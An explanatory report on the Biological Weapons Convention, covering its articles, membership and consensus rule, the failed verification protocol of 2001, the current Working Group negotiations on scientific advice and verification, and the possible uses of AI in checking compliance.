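# The Biological Weapons Convention and Proposals for Scientific Advice on AI Risks

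## What does the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and who runs it?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty under which 189 states have promised never to make or keep biological weapons. It opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It has no inspectors and no standing scientific body. Since 2023 its members have been negotiating ways to strengthen it, including a group of experts who would advise them on what new science means for the ban. Progress in artificial intelligence has made those talks more urgent.

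The Convention's predecessor, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so states could still develop and stockpile them, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). In the 1960s diplomats tried to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, which slowed them down. According to law professor Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov's (2021) introductory note to the treaty, published on the UN's legal website, negotiators agreed in 1971 to take biological weapons first. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union, the latter with six allies, introduced separate but identical drafts. In December the UN General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

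The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. Its fifteen articles together are barely half as long as one article of the later Chemical Weapons Convention, and states have had to use later meetings to settle much of what the text leaves open.

### What the articles require

Under Article I, states parties, the countries legally bound by the Convention, undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Tuzmukhamedov reads "never in any circumstances" as ruling out reciprocity, meaning that a state that suffers a biological attack may not build such weapons in response.

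Article I's list of forbidden acts does not include use. States parties later agreed that any use of biological agents for non-peaceful purposes is in effect a violation of the article, and three of their later conferences reaffirmed this. Article II, which mattered most at the start, requires states to destroy whatever they already hold or divert it to peaceful purposes.

Article III bars states parties from transferring forbidden items "to any recipient whatsoever" and from assisting, encouraging or inducing any state, group of states or international organisation to obtain them. The ban on assistance does not mention terrorist groups or individuals. The UN Security Council covered them separately in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires all states to withhold support from non-state actors seeking such weapons.

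The Convention binds governments, so it applies to companies and individual researchers only through national law. Article IV requires each state to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. In practice this means passing laws, including export controls and criminal penalties.

Three articles cover how states respond to suspected violations and attacks. Under Article V, states parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems that arise. Article VI allows a state to lodge a complaint with the Security Council, supported by all possible evidence, and obliges the others to cooperate if the Council investigates. Under Article VII, states must assist a member if the Council decides that a violation has exposed it to danger. None of the three articles sets up routine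 checks on whether states comply.

Article X sets out what states parties get in return for accepting the ban. It commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology, and to carrying out the treaty without hampering anyone's economic or technological development. States still argue over what this means for trade. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from Geneva by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie, describes a disagreement between exporting countries, which want to keep sovereign control over what they sell, and importing countries, which want protection against refusals.

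Article XII provides for conferences to review how the Convention is working. These reviews must take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", so the duty to keep up with science has been in the treaty from the beginning. Article XII does not assign the job of assessing those developments to any particular body.

### A ban on purposes

Article I covers every biological agent and toxin, whatever its origin or method of production, instead of listing forbidden ones. Whether possession is lawful depends on its purpose, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Tuzmukhamedov's label, "type/quantity/purpose", is useful because it includes the kind and amount of material, which also matter.

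*Dilemmas of a Dual-Use Technology* (1994), an article in *Politics and the Life Sciences*, examines ricin, a poison found in castor beans, as both a possible warfare agent and a substance with expanding medical applications. A government laboratory may lawfully keep a vial of ricin for research on a cancer treatment. If the same country's defence ministry acquires an identical vial to use against an enemy, the country is in breach of the convention from that day, even if nobody ever opens the vial. A laboratory with a medical purpose could also breach the convention if it built up a stock far larger than any research could explain.

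The permitted purposes are fairly wide. Tuzmukhamedov reads "prophylactic" and "protective" as covering vaccines, antidotes, protective clothing and filtration systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross notes in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that states may still produce and keep certain quantities of agents, and test them in laboratories and even in the field. It adds that few weapons or pieces of equipment have a design that could serve only a forbidden purpose. A lawful defence programme can therefore look much like an unlawful one from outside.

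In exchange, the drafters got a ban that does not go out of date. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, argues that because the ban depends on purpose, the Convention applies to a pathogen designed with AI just as it does to a natural one. This seems right for the pathogen itself. States do not have to amend the treaty when a new technique arrives, and as of early 2021 they never had. It is harder to say whether Article I also covers the software before anyone has used it to make an agent.

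Knowledge, equipment or software is dual use if it can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. Much of modern biology is dual use, and so are two kinds of AI system, large language models and biological design tools. Large language models are trained on text, answer questions and can carry out multi-step tasks. Biological design tools are trained on biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. According to CBW Events, when negotiations resumed in Geneva in August 2026, the chair opened by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and states' collective ability to understand how to govern them.

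### Who belongs, and who decides

The convention reached 189 members on 20 May 2025, when Kiribati joined, three months after Comoros. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) still gave that figure in November 2026. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong. CBW Events counts eight states outside the convention. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed. A United Nations membership report from 2024 lists the same eight, plus the two that have since joined. Without Egypt, Israel and Syria, there is an obvious gap in membership in the Middle East, although all three send delegations to meetings.

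The Convention has no governing organisation, so states parties run it through those meetings. The main one is the Review Conference, which they hold at least every five years. It can adopt new commitments, set budgets and create subsidiary bodies. Traditionally it also issues a final declaration that sets out, article by article, how states understand the treaty. States settled the point about use in these declarations.

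The states parties make all decisions by consensus, so a decision passes only if none of them objects. According to Guthrie, delegations rarely get all they want, but they can agree as long as each thinks the good in a text outweighs the bad. The rule also lets a single government block a decision that the other 188 support. At the Ninth Review Conference, in late 2022, 137 delegations met in Geneva for three weeks and on the last day failed to agree on a final declaration. They adopted a set of decisions, which are recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022).

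A three-day Meeting of States Parties takes place each year between Review Conferences. Under decisions made in 2022, it manages the programme of work between conferences, including budgetary and organisational matters, and considers how states have carried out the conference's decisions "as appropriate". States disagree about how much power that wording gives the meeting. The question was still so contentious in August 2026 that the chair of the negotiations set it aside to let other business proceed.

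The annual meeting of states parties has been purely procedural since 2022 because Russian objections over observers have blocked its rules of procedure, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Delegations from 119 states parties came to Geneva for the 2025 meeting, scheduled for 15 to 17 December. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that they adopted an agenda and fixed the dates for 2026, but failed to agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure and closed the meeting on the first day. CBW Events reports that about a dozen delegations spoke about the impasse and none explicitly supported the Russian position. South Africa, speaking for the African states parties, warned that the lack of substantive discussion could reduce confidence in the Convention.

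The only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, a small secretariat within the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva. States parties created it in 2006 and pay for it themselves. It organises meetings, helps countries join the treaty and write the necessary laws, and collects the yearly declarations that states make about their laboratories and programmes. In a 2025 background paper on the Convention, the BWC Implementation Support Unit puts its own size at four staff members, up from three. The fourth post is temporary: the 2022 conference approved it only until 2027, when the Unit's whole mandate also comes up for renewal. (The report of the December 2025 meeting names five officers and an intern; voluntary contributions, which the conference allowed, may explain the difference.)

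Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. *Programme and Budget of the OPCW 2026–2027* (OPCW, 2025) sets spending at €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and plans 210 inspections of chemical industry sites that year and 241 the next. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention share only the costs of their meetings and the Unit. UN rules require the money to be in hand before a meeting can take place, so late payments can put even the meetings at risk. CBW Events reports that delegations discussed enlarging the Unit in December 2025 but reached no conclusion because they had yet to agree on what extra tasks it would have.

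### What the 2022 conference set in motion

The most important decision of the Ninth Review Conference was to create the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, open to all states parties. Its job is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and to recommend them to the membership. The conference gave it seven topics:

1. international cooperation and assistance under Article X
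2. scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention
3. confidence-building and transparency
4. compliance and verification
5. national implementation
6. assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
7. organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

Two further paragraphs of the same document promise new bodies. A cooperation mechanism would support the peaceful exchange that Article X calls for. An advisory mechanism would "review and assess" new science and technology relevant to the treaty and advise states parties about it.

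Both promises are worded cautiously. The conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing" each mechanism, and the Working Group "will make appropriate recommendations" to that end. So neither body exists yet, and each needs consensus twice, first when the Working Group adopts its report and again when a Review Conference (or a special conference, if states request one) acts on it. The paragraph on cooperation specifies a mechanism "open to all States Parties", but the paragraph on scientific advice has no such phrase, so the negotiators had to work out who should sit on the advisory body.

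The two mechanisms are formally separate, but states link them politically. In August 2026 delegations reordered paragraphs of the draft so that the decisions on the two would mirror each other, which Guthrie took as a sign of how closely states connect them. A government that cares mainly about access to biotechnology has little reason to approve the scientific mechanism while the cooperation mechanism is stalled, and the consensus rule lets it withhold approval until both are agreed.

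The conference allotted the Working Group fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish, preferably before the end of 2025, but the group missed that date. It had used fifty of its sixty days when its ninth session opened on 17 August 2026. That session took five more, and the last five run from 7 to 11 December. The Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December and is due to choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, told delegates in August that they might have to find ways for that conference to put parts of the package into effect at once. If it only started another process, implementation would have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032.

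## Why can nobody check whether states comply?

The Convention has no agreed procedures for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether states comply. In 1971 the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors. The United States had given up its own biological weapons two years earlier, thought them of little military use, and was willing to sign a ban without inspections. States later spent six and a half years drafting a system of checks, but the drafting stopped in 2001. That is the main reason nobody checks today, though biology also makes checking hard.

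### What makes biology hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors mostly check quantities of material. A bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large, expensive plants can make, so the International Atomic Energy Agency can compare a country's records with its actual stocks. The agency estimates that eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for one bomb. Chemical inspectors also check quantities, often in tonnes, and they have lists of chemicals that few factories have a legitimate reason to hold.

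Inspectors cannot check compliance by counting stocks of living agents, because the agents multiply. With unlimited food and room, a bacterium that divides every half hour would have 2⁴⁸ descendants after a day, or about 280 trillion. At roughly a trillionth of a gram per cell, they would weigh nearly 300 grams. Real cultures slow down as food runs short, but an inspector who finds exactly the ten vials that a laboratory declared still learns almost nothing about how much the laboratory could hold next month.

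People who think useful verification is possible accept this and want inspectors to look instead for what an army needs to turn a vial of bacteria into a usable weapon. It needs bulk production, munitions, test ranges and trained units, all of which take up space and employ people. This is a good answer for a large military programme, but a much weaker one for a small programme meant for sabotage or assassination, which might fit inside one ordinary laboratory.

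Equipment raises a different problem, because a fermenter (the steel tank in which companies grow microbes) can make vaccine one month and anthrax the next. Inspectors can still ask whether a site or a country's purchases make sense for peaceful work, as United Nations inspectors did in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They found that Iraq had imported nearly forty tonnes of the nutrient medium on which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and could not account for much of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. It admitted much more the following month, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. The inspectors did well, but they needed four years and a defection to get these admissions, even with Security Council powers that no government would grant under an ordinary treaty.

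A state can also destroy the evidence. Heat or disinfectant kills a stock of bacteria quickly, whereas the United States took decades to destroy its chemical weapons. The state can keep a seed culture in a freezer and start again once the inspectors have gone. Advocates of inspection reply that a clean-up is rarely perfect. Genetic tests can detect traces of an organism after cleaning, purchase records have gaps, and staff remember what they did. Inspectors would find less of this evidence the longer they had to wait to get in, so long notice periods would remove most of the benefit of inspection.

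Companies worry about inspectors taking samples, because a production strain may be a firm's most valuable asset and a few cells contain its whole genome. The usual answer is "managed access", in which the host covers sensitive equipment and limits what inspectors may photograph or remove. The OPCW inspects chemical plants this way, and hundreds of companies accept it. In its primer on verifying the Convention, UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, includes the biotechnology industry as a source of advice on how a system might work. It therefore seems that inspections could be designed to protect commercial secrets. Biodefence laboratories are more difficult, because inspecting a government's preparations for some threats can show which others it has not prepared for.

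Whether verification is worth having despite these obstacles depends on how much certainty states want. Delegates who debated the subject in August 2025 accepted that no system would be perfect, but they did not settle how close to perfect it would have to be, according to CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025). US officials have generally asked whether a system would catch a serious violation in time to respond, while supporters of verification ask whether it would make cheating riskier and honest states easier to believe. Declarations and visits could meet the supporters' standard without meeting the US one.

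### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical business. Together with the military's laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people at its height and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. Soviet planners also kept production lines ready to start in wartime, which reduced the need for large permanent stocks.

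In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a military laboratory in the city and asked Moscow for an explanation, but it had no way to send inspectors. Russian president Boris Yeltsin conceded in 1992 that the military had been responsible. The cause was not established until 1994, when a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

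Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and his account led to British and American visits to four Soviet sites in January 1991. The visitors saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, including a chamber for explosive tests with aerosols, and did not believe their hosts' denials of weapons work. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another, beginning with civilian ones. Russia never let the visitors into its main military laboratories, and the arrangement collapsed within a few years. Every year since 2021 the US State Department has declared that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

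A government that lied on this scale would surely also have lied on a declaration form, as sceptics of verification point out. But Biopreparat was too big to hide from people who could walk around its buildings, and the visitors of 1991 needed only days to see that something was wrong. Pasechnik had told them where to look, though, an advantage that a routine inspector would seldom have.

### From 21 measures to a draft protocol

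In 1991 the Third Review Conference asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification purely as a scientific and technical question. The group met four times between March 1992 and September 1993, under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, and assessed 21 possible measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as declarations, satellite and aircraft surveillance, data on transfers, and monitoring of scientific publications. Others required people or instruments on site, such as interviews, visual inspection, audits, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring.

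For each measure, the experts considered how good the information would be, whether it could separate permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and commercial secrets. No measure was enough alone. A satellite can photograph a building but cannot identify what grows inside it, and a declaration is of little use if nobody can compare it with the place it describes. The experts concluded that some measures, especially in combination, could help to varying degrees to raise confidence, but they did not conclude that any combination would reliably detect cheating. Both sides have since quoted their report with some justification.

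Most states thought this was enough to proceed. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all states parties, to draft a legally binding instrument. Negotiations began the next year and moved slowly. BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) still had square brackets, which mark words that states have not agreed on, around both the sixty-day deadline for a first declaration and the word "verification" in its description of the protocol.

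By the end of 1999 negotiators had a fairly full design for a new organisation, but many parts of the text were still in brackets, meaning they were not yet agreed (BWC Ad Hoc Group, *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties*, 1999). States would send declarations to a Technical Secretariat, which would process them and visit sites. It would also investigate suspected violations on request. An Executive Council of elected states would consider the findings and could ask a government to correct the problem within a set time. It could take grave and urgent cases directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Under one bracketed passage, the secretariat would also have collected data on disease outbreaks, partly to help distinguish natural outbreaks from those caused by a violation.

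The Working Group would not accept the voting rules in that text today. Under them, no single government could have blocked a decision. The conference of all members was to seek consensus on matters of substance and, if that failed, wait 24 hours and decide by a two-thirds majority. The Executive Council would normally have needed a two-thirds majority as well.

Tóth, who chaired these talks too, circulated a complete compromise text in March 2001. States would declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, some production plants and certain work on dangerous agents. Staff of the new organisation would briefly visit randomly selected declared sites, chiefly to encourage accurate declarations. A state that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation at a facility or in an area where someone had allegedly used a weapon.

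### Why the United States rejected it

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the draft protocol and that no amount of redrafting would fix it. He argued that the protocol would not catch violators, because there were so many relevant facilities and a cheat would keep its illegal work away from the declared ones. He also argued that visits would put biodefence work and the secrets of American companies at risk. The US government also feared that other states would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment and materials.

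Mahley's point about detection was serious, because random visits to declared sites would not have found an undeclared weapons plant. Supporters of the protocol answered that investigations were meant to find such plants, and that a government with intelligence about a secret site would at last have had somewhere to report it. This only partly answers his point, because investigators would have faced the delays and clean-ups described above.

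His other objections were weaker. Hosts would have kept considerable control over what visitors saw, and several European countries with large pharmaceutical industries were willing to accept the visits. Washington complained that the remaining visits were too weak to be useful, but American negotiators were partly responsible because they had pressed for fewer and less intrusive ones. The compromise text would not have abolished export controls, although several developing countries had wanted stronger limits on them.

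In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the US government had been running secret biodefence projects. In one, officials built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether anyone would notice. Critics took the report as a sign that the government had rejected visits to protect its own secrets. The experiment also supported the American technical argument, because the officials got the plant working without attracting attention.

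The other states could have continued the negotiations without the United States but chose not to. On the last day of the Fifth Review Conference, in December 2001, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. The Obama administration reviewed the question and came to the same view. In a December 2009 speech, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation and Bioterrorism*, it announced that it would not revive the talks because a binding protocol "would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security". States never put the protocol into practice, so how well it would have worked remains a matter of opinion.

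### Declarations that nobody checks

Since 1987 states parties have exchanged yearly declarations known as confidence-building measures. They cover high-containment laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Review Conferences created these declarations, so the duty to submit them is political rather than legal, and states face no penalty for ignoring it. Each state decides whether to publish its own. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchange while its Biopreparat organisation was secretly developing biological weapons.

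Participation has improved a great deal. By 9 December 2025 the Implementation Support Unit had received 117 returns for that year, the sixth annual record in a row, according to CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025). These came from 62 per cent of member states, and the other 72 had not submitted one. The total does not measure how complete or truthful the returns are.

The Working Group has concentrated on getting states to submit more forms. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, proposed training, a better electronic platform, permission for struggling governments to file in stages, and a review of the forms every five years. Russia wants states to report on military laboratories that they operate abroad, which would mostly concern the United States. In August 2026 Peru's delegate produced a compromise on how to handle such proposals, and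 by the end of the session delegations had provisionally agreed on the whole section on confidence-building. None of these measures makes anyone responsible for checking whether the forms are accurate.

### What happens when one state accuses another

Under Article V, a state that suspects a violation can call for a formal meeting of members. Cuba did so in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had dropped a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, on the island. The United States denied it. States examined the evidence in Geneva that August. In December, the diplomats who ran the process reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because of the technical complexity of the case and the time that had passed.

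Russia tried both routes in 2022, after accusing the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity. Arms Control Today (2024) lists the accusations among the events that brought states back to discussing verification. The United States and Ukraine replied that the Ukrainian laboratories in question did public health work, some of it with American money, and UN disarmament officials told the Security Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. A formal meeting under Article V in August and September ended without agreement. In October Russia made the first complaint by any state under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

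The resolution did not get the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. But any of the five permanent members could still veto an investigation of itself or a close ally, which makes Article VI least useful against the states with the greatest military means. The episode also showed a problem that the 2001 debate had mostly overlooked. Without inspectors, Russia could keep repeating its charge, and the accused had no findings from an impartial body to cite in reply.

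Outside the Convention, any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate the alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, under a mechanism that the General Assembly and the Security Council endorsed in 1987 and 1988. The Secretary-General calls on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance. In Syria in 2013, investigators working under the mechanism confirmed within a month that rockets containing the nerve agent sarin had been fired near Damascus, but they had no mandate to say who fired them.

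The UN has never sent a mission under this mechanism over a biological allegation. Such a mission would be harder than the one in Syria, because an attack with a pathogen may look like a natural outbreak for days or weeks. The mechanism also covers only the use of weapons, so the Secretary-General cannot use it to investigate a secret stockpile. Even so, states value it. CBW Events reported that in the August 2025 debate some delegations insisted that nobody should change it until a verification system was in force.

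### The proposed working group on verification

For years after 2001, states could barely discuss verification in formal meetings. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told delegates in August 2026 that the conference's main achievement had been to break "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to an automatic UN transcript. But the present Working Group intends to recommend another group to design a verification system, and will not design one itself.

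In the draft of 1 October 2025, the BWC Working Group called for an "open-ended" working group, meaning one that any state party may join. It would develop measures to build confidence in compliance and to detect and deter violations. The draft asked it to consider:

- approaches that work on site and from a distance
- mandatory declarations, which confidence-building measures could complement but not replace
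- scientific developments that could strengthen or weaken verification
- how measures might work in combination
- what institutions would be needed, possibly including a new organisation
- fast ways to investigate alleged violations without exposing security or commercial secrets
- training for experts in every region

Anyone who took part in the 1990s negotiations would recognise most of this list. A few delegations want to build directly on VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group, while others would prefer to start afresh. The October draft allows both approaches. It would let the new group reconsider old measures, and it preserves the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which states have never formally ended. It also encourages governments to run voluntary trial inspections with industry and report the results. That may be its most useful suggestion, because trials would replace some of the guesswork about what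 visitors would see and what companies would lose.

States already agree on some basics. In August 2025, according to CBW Events, delegates broadly accepted that a system should cover laboratories, production facilities and pathogen collections. They also agreed that it should begin with national declarations, which an international body would then evaluate. They disagreed about the next step, and some were uneasy about using open sources, which can mean anything from scientific papers to satellite images. (Whether AI could help to analyse such material has since become a question of its own.)

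The October 2025 draft gave the group twenty days of meetings a year, a figure still in brackets. The Implementation Support Unit estimated the cost at about US$600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's current budget. An inspectorate would cost far more. In *BTWC Working Group*, a statement on compliance and verification, the Dutch delegation called twenty days moderate by past standards but possibly a lot in present circumstances, and asked whether other governments could spare experts for that long.

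### What should it verify, and would it bind anyone?

States disagree about which of the treaty's promises the new system should verify. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States proposed in February that the new group should concentrate on Articles I and II, the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Many delegations objected. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, and the American wording would have left out Article III, which forbids helping anyone else to acquire biological weapons. Others wanted verification to cover "all provisions of the Convention", which would include cooperation under Article X. A government that refused an export licence might then have to defend its decision to the verifiers.

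Delegations reached a partial compromise on 21 August 2026, the last day of the ninth session. The Dutch facilitator proposed three sub-paragraphs based on the structure of Article I. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said they covered prohibited activities, then agents and toxins, including their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. Nobody objected, and by the end of the day delegations had agreed on almost all the sub-paragraphs about what the new group might discuss. The compromise gives the group an agenda but leaves the hard choices to the experts and diplomats who would sit on it.

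Delegates have found it harder to agree on whether the measures should be legally binding. The Working Group's mandate refers to "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase meant to leave the question open. When the phrase reappeared in the draft in February 2026, some delegates repeated their 2022 argument that no effective verification system is voluntary. Others answered that voluntary measures could supplement a binding core. The Dutch facilitator consulted both groups and advised returning to the chair's original wording. In August the United States questioned the phrase again, and on 20 August the facilitator still listed legal force among the open problems. CBW Events reported no settlement when the session closed the next day.

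American policy on verification has shifted. In a working paper that the United Nations published in 2023, the United States wrote that success required effective measures, "including possibly legally-binding measures", but argued that biological weapons needed a different approach to verification from other weapons of mass destruction. It told the December 2023 meeting that a package of measures could lead to negotiations on a supplementary agreement. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention using an AI verification system. His diplomats have since tried to narrow the scope of verification and have questioned words that their government used three years ago.

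A Chinese policy paper of November 2025, quoted in CBW Events (2025), calls for "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism". Russia has also long asked for a return to protocol negotiations, and it can say that the existing procedures failed it in 2022. In the December 2025 talks, Russia spoke more often than any other delegation to suggest or answer amendments. CBW Events' *‘Slow, slow, park, park, slow’* (2025) leaves open whether Russia wanted a better text or was trying to use up the time.

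European governments have done much to keep verification under discussion. In its statement, the Netherlands credits the Working Group with reviving a discussion that had "stood still for two decades", and a Dutch diplomat brokered the August compromise. The European Union has long favoured verification in principle, though its members have tended to care more about finding measures that would work than about completing a protocol quickly.

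The Non-Aligned Movement, to which most developing countries belong, has for decades demanded a binding agreement that covers every article of the Convention. Its members stress different parts of this demand. In August 2026 India asked for any verification arrangements to apply to all states parties in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". A year earlier Iran wanted every element of the Working Group's mandate treated equally, while other delegations proposed giving priority to verification or the two new mechanisms.

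Delegations also disagree about how the new group should make decisions. The October 2025 draft requires it to adopt its final report by consensus. Some states want consensus for every decision, which would let any government whose compliance might later be checked block the group's decisions. CBW Events noted in August 2025 that the few states pressing hardest for this included some that had recently blocked consensus.

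By the version of 27 August 2026 (Rev.7), delegations had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the whole report, including passages settled only in informal talks. These provisional agreements lapse if delegations fail to adopt the complete document. If they do adopt it, and the 2027 Review Conference creates the new group, that group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032 under the October 2025 draft, unless states call a special conference sooner. Negotiators would then still have to finish the text of any binding agreement, and governments would have to ratify it.

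## Could AI help to check compliance?

AI can already sort documents, compare records and trace some engineered DNA to the laboratory that made it. These abilities could help people decide where to look for a violation. Deciding whether a state has broken the Convention is much harder, and the American proposal that brought the idea to diplomats' attention did not explain how an AI system would do it.

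### The American proposal

President Donald Trump said on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (*Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, 2025). He linked the plan to "reckless experiments overseas", which he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic, and hoped that the UN could play a constructive role.

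The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a January 2026 assessment by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, reports that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. Zanders judged from Trump's delivery that the pledge was in the prepared text, so it was probably agreed policy. But Trump did not say what data the system would use, who would run it, or what would happen after it raised an alarm. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

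The announcement was still a surprise because the United States had long opposed a protocol. In 2018 it told other members that a binding verification system must give reasonable confidence that states were complying with Articles I and II. If the United States still holds to that standard, an AI system would have to meet it too.

Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant", Fluegel (2025) reported in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. As of 4 December, however, Fluegel had found no further American action since the speech. On 15 December the United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva. "What exactly is AI?" was the first discussion topic listed on its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025).

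The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. The Trench reports that he suggested using AI to improve confidence-building declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and investigate attacks, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would ensure that such a system worked, the American officials avoided the question. The United States submitted no working paper on the subject to that month's negotiations.

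There has been little sign of progress since then. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 negotiations mention no American design for the system. Trump addressed the General Assembly again on 22 September 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) lists AI among his main subjects but not biological weapons, though he may have mentioned them in passing. Two days later, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the American and Chinese presidents to use their meeting to start work on AI and biological weapons, where it saw a "leadership vacuum".

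Researchers have done more of the practical work. In August, UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit invited several groups to Geneva to present tools they had built or were developing (UNIDIR, 2026). Most of these tools have narrower purposes than the one Trump announced.

### Reading what governments write down

Checking the confidence-building forms is probably the easiest task for AI. Governments send them as scanned pages, electronic templates and free text, which makes them hard to compare. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes how a large language model could extract each facility, activity and law, put them in a table, and flag inconsistencies, such as a laboratory that appears in one year's form but not the next.

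As of March 2026, nobody had used AI for this reporting. The closest experience comes from customs and financial regulators. Missing forms are also a serious problem. Only 60 of the 189 states parties had filed every year since 2020, and by mid-2025 another 35 had never filed. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mostly to overstretched administrations, so AI might do more good by helping officials fill in the forms than by helping others check them. Checking would mainly catch carelessness, because the software would find no inconsistency if a government told the same lie every year.

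Trade records are more promising as evidence, because a weapons programme has to buy things. The software would read licence applications, product descriptions and certificates naming the final user, then suggest which export rules apply and warn officials when documents resemble earlier forgeries. South Korea has deployed such a system for nuclear items. Australia offers exporters of defence goods a chatbot, whose help guide warns that its answers may be wrong. Smith and colleagues give no accuracy figures for either system, and neither specialises in biology.

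Software might well have detected Iraq's huge purchases of growth medium, but only if several exporting countries had pooled their records, which contain commercial secrets. Some researchers suggest storing certificates on a distributed ledger, a shared record that shows if anyone has altered an entry. This would make a certificate harder to alter after a company had filed it, but the certificate could still have been false when it was filed.

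Scientific publications are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. A model could scan papers, preprints and genetic databases for work that seems to lack a peaceful explanation, but dual-use research is hard to sort this way, and a secret programme would publish very little. A sudden drop in publications can itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American research on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and guessed that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb. But scientists stop publishing for many innocent reasons, and software that flagged every gap as suspicious would waste much of investigators' time.

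### Watching buildings and fermenters

Software trained on labelled satellite images can mark new buildings, fences or ventilation equipment at far more sites than human analysts could watch. For biological weapons, this use remains "largely conceptual", according to Smith and colleagues. One obstacle is that researchers have very few confirmed modern weapons plants on which to train or test a model.

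Human analysts have the same difficulty interpreting what they see. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* published images of new construction at Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian military site where the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons. Experts saw features typical of high-containment laboratories, including rows of air-handling units. Russia describes its research there as defensive. A defensive laboratory needs the same ventilation as an offensive one, so even a perfect image-reading system could only have identified a building for investigators to ask about.

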